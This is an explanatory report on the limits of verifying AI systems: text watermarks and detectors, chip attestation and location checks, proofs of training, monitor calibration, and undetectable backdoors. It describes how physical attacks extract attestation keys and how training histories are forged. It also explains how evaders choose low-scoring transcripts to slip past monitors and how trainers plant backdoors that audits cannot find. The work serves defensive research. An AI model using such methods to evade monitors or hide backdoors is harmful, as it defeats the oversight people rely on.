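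The same calculation applies when a court examines one document. With the original rates, a flag is 24 times as likely for a marked text as for an unmarked one, so it multiplies the odds that the document is marked by 24. If the other evidence put those odds at 1 to 19, they become 24 to 19, or a 56% chance that the document carries the watermark. Repeated checks make a false flag more likely. If a school tests 30 unmarked texts by the same student and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 26%.

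Even a detector with no false positives could mislead the school. Suppose another 300 students wrote their answers in their first language and had Claude translate them. If the detector also flags 24% of these translations, it will flag 72 students who did their own thinking, alongside the 120 who didn't. Theorems about false positives don't cover those 72 students, because their texts do carry the watermark.

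A negative result can be just as misleading. In the simulation, Delbianco and colleagues calibrated one detector on unedited text and then tested it on watermarked texts in which 15% of the tokens had changed. The detector wrongly reported no support for a watermark in 80% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the type of text. A defendant could not rely on such a result to show that a person wrote the document.

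### Who can check the detector

In early December, Anthropic's text detector was still in private preview. Anthropic lists regulators, the police, journalists, independent researchers and educational organisations among the groups that can apply. Some companies that must check their own Claude output can also get access. Most people cannot test a text, as Stellman (2026) observed in November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed metadata, which is a separate system.

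The Code allows providers to restrict access to text detectors while the results are less reliable, as long as verified experts with a legitimate need can still use them. Restricting access can also improve security, because an attacker who can query a detector freely can check whether an attempt to remove or forge a watermark has worked. Delbianco and colleagues warn that the exception creates a poor incentive, because a provider with a less reliable detector may have more grounds to restrict access to it.

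Removal tools appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement, but restricted access to its detector has made them hard to judge. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) summarises a survey of the tools by the news site Bleeping Computer. One project had more than 4,500 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which showed demand. However, neither its users nor the sellers of similar tools could test a cleaned text against the detector.

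Many of the tools only strip metadata or hidden characters. Anthropic says its text watermark uses no hidden characters, so stripping such characters would leave the mark intact. Removing the mark requires substantial rewriting, and one developer admitted this part of his tool did not work yet. These failures are only weak evidence that the watermark is robust, because ordinary paraphrasing usually removed SynthID-Text's mark in laboratory tests.

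Outsiders also don't know how Anthropic turns token scores into a verdict. With a simple average of the scores, one can calculate the false-positive rate directly. SynthID-Text can also use a detector trained on examples, but *TextSeal* (2026) rejects trained detectors because their results depend on the training texts, and notes that a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation. Neither of Anthropic's two explanations specifies which kind of detector the company uses or gives an error rate.

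Anthropic has to keep the key secret, because anyone who had it could forge the mark, but the error rates don't need to be secret. Delbianco and colleagues propose that providers publish these rates for each language, text length and amount of editing, along with the cases in which the detector fails. Researchers with preview access could measure the false-positive rate themselves by testing documents written before Claude existed, since any flag on those would be false. If none of 300,000 such documents were flagged, the researchers could be 95% confident that the false-positive rate for similar texts is below about one in 100,000.

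## Controls on AI computing, their proofs and the attacks on them

Controls on AI computing usually depend on a key inside a chip, and the person with the most reason to cheat often owns that chip. By contrast, Anthropic can keep its watermark key on its own servers.

Governments want these controls to show what each chip is running, where it is and how much computing it does. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China and wants to know whether smugglers have moved them. A treaty limiting the training of powerful models would also need evidence of how each country had used its chips.

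The strength of evidence needed depends on the attacker. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, classifies attackers by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. A large American technology company would take few risks. A shell company might spend heavily but would want to stay hidden, while a hostile state might not care about being discovered. Against hostile states, the report calls for "provably secure" software or hardware.

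### Attestation

Attestation is a signed report of a machine's hardware and the software it is running. A checker sends the machine a random number. The chip computes short digests of its firmware and settings, then signs them and the random number with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. The checker verifies the signature and compares the digests with a list of approved values. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't replay an old report.

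NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, offers this in its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service. According to NVIDIA, a program on each server collects signed measurements from the server's GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. An NVIDIA service compares them with reference values created along with the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand. A pass means the chip is genuine and had approved firmware and settings at that moment. It does not show which models ran on the chip that day or how much computing the chip did.

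The security argument for such a protocol is simple. Suppose an attacker has collected *q* genuine reports and now wants to pass a check with altered firmware. It has to forge a signature, find altered firmware with the same digest as an approved version, or hope that the checker's new number matches one in its collection. If the numbers have 256 bits, its chance of success is at most

*A*_sign + *A*_digest + *q* / 2^256,

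where the first two terms are the attacker's best chances of forging a signature and of matching a digest. Even with 2^60 old reports, the last term is only 2^-196. Cryptographers have studied signatures and digests for decades, so the other two terms should also be tiny.

The argument assumes that only the chip has the signing key and that the chip measures itself correctly. Anyone who extracts the key can sign any report. *A*_sign is then 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

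### The physical attacks of 2025

Many cloud companies offer confidential computing, in which a protected part of the processor keeps a customer's data encrypted in memory so that even the server's operator can't read it. Intel's attestation keys depend on the same protection. In autumn 2025 researchers announced three attacks on this protection, each using a cheap device attached to a server's memory.

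| Attack | Researchers' institutions | Memory | Cost of device | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read protected data |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and Synkhronix | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines |

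KU Leuven emphasised that an attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. TEE.fail matters most for new equipment because the two earlier attacks worked only on older DDR4 memory (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). Estimates of how long TEE.fail takes range from 3 to 15 minutes.

With an extracted key, the TEE.fail team could forge reports at will. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, describes a forged Intel report that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements made no sense. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that extracted keys also let them compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without its protections.

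The extracted keys belonged to Intel and AMD processors, so the attack does not show that a GPU's own key is as cheap to extract. But Tee and Happel (2026), citing an NVIDIA white paper, write in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that the company's confidential computing is not designed to resist advanced physical attacks. They think an owner with laboratory equipment could potentially extract a GPU's keys.

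None of the three attacks broke a signature scheme. SC Media traces TEE.fail to deterministic memory encryption, which always gives the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. An observer can therefore see when data repeats at an address, as in Trevisan's exercise. The designers accepted this for speed because they assumed no attacker would be watching the memory traffic.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside their threat models. According to the Ethereum forum post, Intel's memory encryption can't be repaired with a software update, and AMD plans no update. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks.

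### Why the exclusion works for cloud customers

A company that rents a server worries mostly about malicious software, other customers and administrators who can log in remotely. Confidential computing addresses all three. A physical attacker would have to enter the data centre, open the server and also control its operating system. The cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect, and a customer who distrusts it can go elsewhere. Excluding physical attackers from the security guarantee is therefore reasonable for most customers, although the attacks weakened the case for it by showing how little a dishonest technician would need.

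The vendors' threat model excludes the attacker that a check for export control or treaty verification is supposed to catch. In those settings, the suspect owns the building, employs the guards, controls the operating system, and can spend months on an attack in private. A $1,000 device also costs very little compared with a server full of AI chips.

The exclusion is already a problem for some blockchain networks, where strangers contribute their own machines and use attestation to show that they are running the right software. TEE.fail demonstrates its attack on a test version of one such network.

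*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to deceive inspectors after the real equipment had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The cost or difficulty of TEE.fail would probably not deter people willing to do this.

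Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be useful even if some people can evade it, because evasion costs money and risks discovery. This is a good argument for using attestation as one check among several, but it concerns deterrence and doesn't restore the cryptographic guarantee.

### How far away a chip can be

A location check adds timing to attestation. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. The signal can't make the round trip faster than light, so if the reply arrives after time *t*, the chip is at most *ct*/2 from the landmark, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 km.

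IAPS also gives a tighter bound based on the speed of light in optical fibre, which is about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A round trip of 10 milliseconds then corresponds to 1,000 km. This bound assumes that the signal travelled through fibre, so a radio link could break it, whereas the vacuum bound holds for any signal.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one proves almost nothing because the owner can always delay it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore warns against treating a long delay as evidence that a chip is outside a forbidden region.

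Ordinary internet traffic is also often slow because it takes indirect routes. IAPS reports an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. At the speed of light, a 356-millisecond round trip limits the distance only to 53,400 km, which is more than the circumference of the Earth.

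A useful check needs landmarks close to the places where chips are allowed. Qingdao in China is about 600 km from Seoul, so a landmark in Seoul that receives a reply in less than 4 milliseconds can rule out Qingdao. Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a reply there would have to arrive within 0.67 milliseconds. IAPS expected that chips at their reported locations might fail a test based on the speed of light in a vacuum more than half the time, even when they were fairly close to a landmark. It still thought a basic system was worth building and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

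Some systems estimate a chip's location by combining delays from many landmarks, but these estimates are easier to manipulate than the simple bound. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which added delays could move a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

### The key and the computation

The signed reply shows the distance to whatever holds the key, which is the chip's distance only if the key is still inside it. If the owner has extracted the key, a decoy near the landmark can answer while the chip works in another country. IAPS explicitly assumes that the chip keeps its key secret from the attacker. TEE.fail showed that owners can break this assumption cheaply for some processors.

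A correct location may also reveal little about the computation. The chip near the landmark may be idle while unregistered chips run the computation elsewhere, or a customer in a restricted country may be using it over the internet. Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best and can't show who is using a chip, according to an assessment by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

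Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small manufacturing differences instead of a key. Their program makes parts of the GPU race one another, and the order in which they finish forms a fingerprint. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many random inputs before selling the chip, and the checker would later ask for one of them. In a test on 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs identified it every time.

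Timing is a serious problem for this method. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the checker has to subtract this computing time to get the travel time. An error of 1%, or 29 milliseconds, would add 4,350 km to the possible distance. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner who ran the program faster than expected could use the time saved to move the chip farther away. They also have no proof that an owner can't predict a chip's fingerprint without having the chip, and they have not tested whether fingerprints stay stable over a chip's life. For now, using fingerprints means relying on a new assumption about hardware instead of a tested one about signatures, though extracting a key would no longer be enough to cheat.

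### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's requirement

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require companies to keep track of advanced AI chips after export. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding the act to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed to add it, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

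The Chip Security Act might not require a cryptographic check. An earlier version, House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepted on-site audits, certifications by American companies, timed replies to landmark servers, or other government-approved methods. Faisal describes the current bill as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. Some exporters might therefore comply entirely through inspections, which replica servers can defeat.

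The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

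On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence software. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and would let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system assesses location from server data and communication delays. The announcement is strong evidence that some tracking is feasible, but it doesn't show that tracking would withstand an owner who attacks the hardware.

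Voltgrid News found no start date, no list of covered chips and no explanation of what happens to companies that refuse. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. On the older Hopper chips, it can monitor performance but can't check a signed report. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration of location checks on the H100, a Hopper chip, so NVIDIA might be able to extend the service.

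Fleet Intelligence also works only if its program is running on the customer's server, and a smuggler who never installs it will send no reports. The system can then help only if someone has a list of the chips that should be reporting and investigates those that don't. Avellar and Grunewald note that delay-based checks also reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

### Proof-of-learning

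Verifying that a chip is genuine and in the right country doesn't show what its owner trained on it. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a way for a developer to show that it had done the work of training a model. They designed it mainly for ownership disputes, in which a thief might have a copy of the finished model but no record of its training.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data used in each interval. A verifier repeats the training steps for some of the intervals and checks that the resulting weights are close to the saved ones. They won't match exactly, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, so the verifier has to allow some error.

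Jia and colleagues used analysis and experiments to argue that forging such a history would take at least as much work as training the model. They gave no reduction, so proof-of-learning, despite its name, had no cryptographic security proof.

A year later, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Rui Zhang and colleagues forged training histories using much less computation than training requires. They constructed data that appeared to lead from one set of weights to another. The original argument had assumed that finding such data would take too much computation.

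Congyu Fang, Jia and colleagues found in *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) that some existing forgeries were hard to reproduce or would fail if the verifier changed its settings. Their own forgeries worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation that earlier ones did. They also traced the assumptions missing from a proof of security to open problems in the theory of learning. To resolve these, researchers would need to understand much better which sequences of weights real training can produce.

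Those open problems matter because the verifier tolerates some error. If every calculation gave exactly the same result everywhere, a false step would be easy to reject. A verifier that accepts approximate results also accepts some that no honest training run would have produced, and nobody yet knows how easily a forger can find them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training and inference

Cryptographers can prove exactly what computation was run, but this takes much more computation. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer first publishes commitments to its weights and training data, which keep both hidden but prevent the developer from changing them later. The developer then proves that applying the stated training algorithm to the committed data produces the committed weights. If the proof system is sound, a developer who ran a different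 computation could almost never produce an acceptable proof.

Such a proof does not depend on a secret in the chip, so owners who open their servers, extract every key and alter the firmware still cannot prove a false statement. It relies only on mathematical assumptions and on the correctness of the software that generates and checks the proofs. The 2025 attack on Fiat-Shamir is a reason to check how a proof system generates its challenges and who wrote the program it proves.

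Proofs of training have been slow to generate in the results published so far, even for small models. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, describes Kaizen, a system for such proofs, which was tested on an image model with 10 million weights. Proving one training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. The final proof was 1.63 megabytes, and checking it took 130 milliseconds regardless of the number of steps.

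An earlier system, *zkDL* (2023), by Haochen Sun and colleagues, took less than a second per step on a network of similar size. Kaizen is slower mostly because it also combines the proofs of all steps into a single short one. Leading language models have many thousands of times as many weights as either network and are trained on trillions of words.

Inference, the use of a trained model, takes less computation to prove than training because it doesn't involve thousands of updates. Sun and colleagues' *zkLLM* (2024) could prove a calculation by a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. The calculation itself normally takes about a second or less on a modern GPU. *zkGPT* (2025), by Wenjie Qu and colleagues, reduced the proving time for the much smaller GPT-2 to less than 25 seconds. These proving times might be acceptable for occasional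 checks of important answers, but they are far too long for every response from a popular chatbot.

These systems also replace the rounded decimal arithmetic that AI chips normally use with whole-number arithmetic. Unless a developer runs its model in that form or shows that the difference doesn't matter, the proof applies to a slightly different model from the one in use, much as the SSH proof applied to a protocol without a length field.

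A verifier must also decide what the proof should establish. Proving that a model came from a hidden dataset doesn't show that the dataset is harmless or that the developer had the right to use it. Each such property needs a precise definition and its own proof, and many properties that regulators care about have no precise definition.

### Runs that nobody declares

Even a perfect proof of a declared training run gives no information about other runs. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and proves that it used them for a permitted run lasting 60 days. If inspectors visit after 100 days, the company still has 400,000 chip-days to account for. It may say that the chips were idle, under repair or serving customers, and the proof can neither support nor contradict this. Chips the company never registered would not appear in the calculation.

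In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a system that would address undeclared runs. It has three parts:

- Firmware on each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the weights in its memory, in a form that inspectors can check later without learning the weights themselves.
- Developers keep enough information about each run to show inspectors how they produced the weights in any snapshot.
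- Governments track the supply of chips, so that nobody can build up a large stock in secret.

Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the owner to explain every snapshot they found. A small sample can be enough, because a large training run uses many chips. If a forbidden run used 1% of the registered chips and each of these held a snapshot from it, inspectors who examined 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such snapshot. If only a tenth of the run's chips held a snapshot, they would need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance.

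The calculation assumes that the owner has not altered the firmware or erased the snapshots, which a physical attack could make possible. It also assumes that the forbidden chips are in the register from which inspectors draw their sample, since they will never select a smuggled chip that is missing from it, however many others they examine.

Shavit's scheme also needs a reliable way to match a snapshot to an honest account of training, which he described as a new variant of the proof-of-learning problem. The later forgeries show how difficult this is. The scheme is more useful as a list of what a verifier would have to establish than as a finished protocol. It shows that a proof of training must come with a count of the chips and a record of what they did the rest of the time.

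### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

One response to physical attacks is to build chips that their owners can't open without destroying them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing each AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor could encrypt and sign information about the chip's work and enforce rules about what the chip may do. Proposals of this type are known as FlexHEG.

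The design responds to attacks like TEE.fail by putting the memory connection inside the enclosure, where an owner could not attach hardware to it without breaking in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which tampering would make the chip destroy itself. It estimates that development would take one to two years, and that mass production and fitting the device to existing chips would take another year.

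The guarantee processor could also require a firmware update about every three months and block the AI chip if none arrived. A smuggled chip would then stop working unless its new owner could obtain updates or defeat the lock. Whoever signs the updates would control the chip, which some countries might find hard to accept. Nellis and Martina report in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that NVIDIA has already had to deny that its existing chips contain backdoors.

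Engineers could prove many properties of such a system. The guarantee processor could run a small, public program, and a proof checker could confirm that the program follows its rules, as with the Signal software. The processor's messages could use standard encryption and signatures. No comparable theorem covers the enclosure, because mathematics can't rule out a new drill, chemical or imaging method. Testers can only attack sample enclosures and report how long they last, and a state that buys thousands of chips can afford to destroy many while learning how to break in.

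ARIA, the British agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, commissioned *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), which considers designs ranging from firmware changes on existing chips to new hardware with built-in protection. Firmware changes would be quicker to introduce, but the owner would still have physical access to unprotected hardware. The FlexHEG overview describes the proposal as technically challenging and treats its guarantees as goals for future engineering.

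Even a working enclosure would not control chips outside the system. In the plan described in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), countries would agree on a trusted design, oversee chip production and manage the existing stock of powerful chips without enclosures. The paper acknowledges that any technical threshold for which chips count as relevant to AI will be imperfect. Intelligence agencies would also keep searching for violations, since no signature from a registered chip can reveal an undeclared factory or data centre.

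## Theorems about detectors, filters and model audits

To find out what an AI system is doing, people have to examine its inputs, outputs or the model itself. Besides monitors, they use text detectors, which estimate whether a person wrote an essay, and audits, which search a finished model for hidden behaviour.

The maker of a detector, filter or model audit might promise few false alarms, few misses on familiar kinds of cases, or few misses against someone trying to evade it. A short argument can prove that false alarms will be few, and a similar argument works for misses on familiar cases if there are enough examples of them. Neither argument works against someone trying to evade the tool, and several theorems show that some evasion is impossible to detect efficiently.

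### Calibrating a monitor

Suppose a monitor gives every transcript a suspicion score. A company runs it on 999 transcripts the company knows are harmless and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The monitor then flags any new transcript that scores above the threshold.

If a new harmless transcript comes from the same source as the 999, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 in the combined group. The monitor flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the transcripts would not change the probability of seeing them.

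The proof needs no hardness assumption and does not depend on how the monitor works. Even a monitor that assigns random scores satisfies the guarantee while catching only 1% of harmful transcripts, so the guarantee does not limit how many the company's monitor could miss.

The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 999 transcripts that the company might have collected, just as the false-positive bounds for watermarks are averages over keys. For nine in ten sets of transcripts, the true rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.6%. The 1% is also an average over users. If security researchers write 2% of the harmless transcripts and receive all the false alarms, the monitor can flag half of theirs and still meet the guarantee.

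Guaranteeing a lower false alarm rate takes more transcripts known to be harmless. With 999 of them, the lowest rate the company can guarantee is 0.1%, which it gets by flagging only transcripts that score higher than all 999. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a million would take about a million.

The guarantee fails when the data shift. Suppose a new product starts to supply 5% of the harmless transcripts, and 30% of its transcripts score above the old threshold. If the false-alarm rate for the rest is still 1%, the overall rate rises to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 2.5%. Harmful transcripts included in the original collection by mistake cause a different problem. If there are ten and they have the ten highest scores, the threshold rises to the lowest of those scores. False alarms become rarer, but the monitor misses harmful transcripts that it would otherwise have caught.

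A company can calibrate for misses in the same way. If it has 99 examples of misuse and flags everything that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of them, the monitor will miss a new example from the same source at most 5% of the time. But a single threshold has to meet both targets, which is possible only if the scores separate harmful transcripts from harmless ones well enough. The 5% limit also doesn't apply to someone trying to evade the monitor, because they choose a transcript that will score low, and it therefore doesn't come from the same source as the 99 examples.

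### A detector that stays calibrated and stops working

A detector's misses can increase sharply even when nobody is trying to evade it. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language models from three companies rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. They trained detectors to recognise the rewrites and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

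A detector trained on a company's earlier models usually caught at least 85% of the rewrites by the company's next model. The two exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer, at 3.8%, although the detector for Meta's previous model had caught 99.2%. Updating a detector can also make it miss rewrites by older models. Detectors trained on the three newest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4. Detection failed most when a model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessor's.

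Running all 23 detectors together catches nearly everything but also raises more false alarms. If the detectors' errors were independent, the combination would flag about 21% of human abstracts. It actually flagged 11.9%, because the errors partly overlapped. When Nakajima and Mizuno recalibrated the combination as a single detector, its false alarm rate returned to about 1%, but it missed one in six of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

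They also tested Pangram, a commercial detector, which flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram to screen one of its tracks and, based on the results, rejected 178 submissions without review.

### A limit on every text detector

Detectors that work without a watermark look for natural differences between human and AI writing. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on all such detectors that depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. TV is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

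The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. A detector can catch 90% of AI texts at that false-positive rate only if TV is at least 0.89.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance over all thresholds as its AUROC, the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUROC equals the area under a curve that plots the share of AI texts caught against the share of human texts flagged. The curve can rise above the diagonal by at most TV and can't go above 1, so

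AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For a TV of 0.2, this is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

The theorem holds for any two sources and for detectors with unlimited computing power. Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that detection would get harder as language models improved, which assumes that better models write more like people. Their evidence came from small networks trained on artificial three-token sequences and from GPT-2 texts with the vocabulary reduced to five groups of tokens. In both experiments, larger models had a smaller total variation distance. They acknowledged that this distance is extremely difficult to estimate for real text.

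### More text makes detection easier

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but replied that a detector often has more than one sample. A small difference between two sources becomes easier to detect with more samples.

Suppose a feature appears in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance (TV) for a single sentence is 0.1, and a detector that judges by the feature is wrong 45% of the time. In 100 independent sentences, the feature appears about 55 times if an AI wrote them and about 45 times if a human did, and a detector with a cutoff at 50 is wrong about 16% of the time. With 500 sentences, the error rate is about 1%.

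The number of samples needed generally grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance, so halving the distance takes about four times as much text. In one experiment, giving a simple detector two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

Sentences in real text depend on one another because writers keep to a topic and repeat phrases. Chakraborty and colleagues proved a second version of the theorem for dependent samples, in which detection requires more text as the dependence increases. The theorem is therefore much more useful to an investigator, who can collect hundreds of posts from a suspicious social media account, than to a teacher, who may have just one essay.

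The two theorems are compatible because the bound applies to a fixed amount of text, and the reply shows how the bound rises with more text. Neither theorem can determine how much human and AI writing differ today.

### What current detectors achieve

The same bound lets measurements show how far apart AI and human texts are. If a detector catches many AI texts and flags few human ones, the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources must be large. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 collections. Pangram 4.1 and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of texts written entirely by AI and flagged about 0.01% of human texts in English. TV was therefore about 0.97 or more on these collections, whereas Sadasivan and colleagues had expected in 2023 that TV would shrink.

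One member of the team works at the company that makes Pangram, but other comparisons also favour Pangram. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors on 1,992 passages. Only Pangram kept false positives at or below 0.5% without missing much AI text, and it also remained effective on text disguised by a commercial tool. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first of seven.

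These results depend on what counts as AI text. Even the best model that Desai and colleagues tested recognised only 81% of the texts in which a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or polished the prose. The lightest edits in that group changed a median of 2% of the words, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the results count as AI text. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found high false-positive rates for Pangram and other detectors, particularly under definitions that do not depend on who first produced the text. A university that forbids any use of AI and one that forbids only wholly generated essays therefore need to test the same detector in different ways.

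False alarms are also much easier to measure than misses. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both very rarely labelled these essays as AI, but false alarms were more common when "mixed" labels counted too. The researchers could not estimate how many AI essays the detectors missed, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI.

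AI-text detectors have had mixed results against evasion. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate of an OpenAI detector from 100% to 60%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Pangram's success against one disguising tool in 2025 is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the detector would work against other or later tools.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

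An auditor's task is harder because the person who built the model may have hidden a backdoor in it, a behaviour that someone can set off with a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could later sell applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval, such as changing a few digits in the amount requested.

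"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two theorems about backdoors that a model's trainer can hide in it. The first covers an auditor who can submit inputs and see the answers but can't look inside the model. The altered model gives its normal answer unless the input contains a valid digital signature. An auditor who found any input on which the altered and original models differ would therefore have forged a signature. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, as did the earliest undetectable watermark. Seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make a new one.

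The other theorem concerns an auditor who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It covers only two simple types of network, each with one hidden layer. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure exactly but rigs the random numbers it starts from. An auditor who could tell the rigged numbers from fair ones could solve a problem believed to be hard. For one type of network, this problem is finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which lack the structure that Anthropic's quantum algorithm uses. For the other, the proof relies on planted clique, the problem of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random graph.

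Goldwasser and colleagues describe the full-access result as a proof of concept. It covers networks in which training adjusts only the second layer and leaves the first random. Training a modern language model changes all of its weights many times, and the theorem does not show that a backdoor would survive this or stay hidden. The theorem is also asymptotic, like those about undetectable watermarks.

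Even so, the theorems show limits on what an audit can establish by testing. If 100,000 randomly chosen inputs produce no bad behaviour, an auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.003% of similar inputs would. That is useful evidence about ordinary use, but the auditor would almost never find by chance a trigger that the attacker can use at will.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

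Some defences don't require detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested having the company prove that it ran the agreed training procedure, which it could do with a zero-knowledge proof of training. The proof would also have to show that the random numbers were fair, since the attacker may have tampered only with those. Another suggestion was to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This removes the backdoor if the trigger is a much smaller change than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. Further training is less promising, because an attacker can rewrite any network so that the usual training updates leave it unchanged.

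*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it or looking inside the model. The methods draw on random self-reducibility, which lets someone work out the answer to one question from the answers to random ones.

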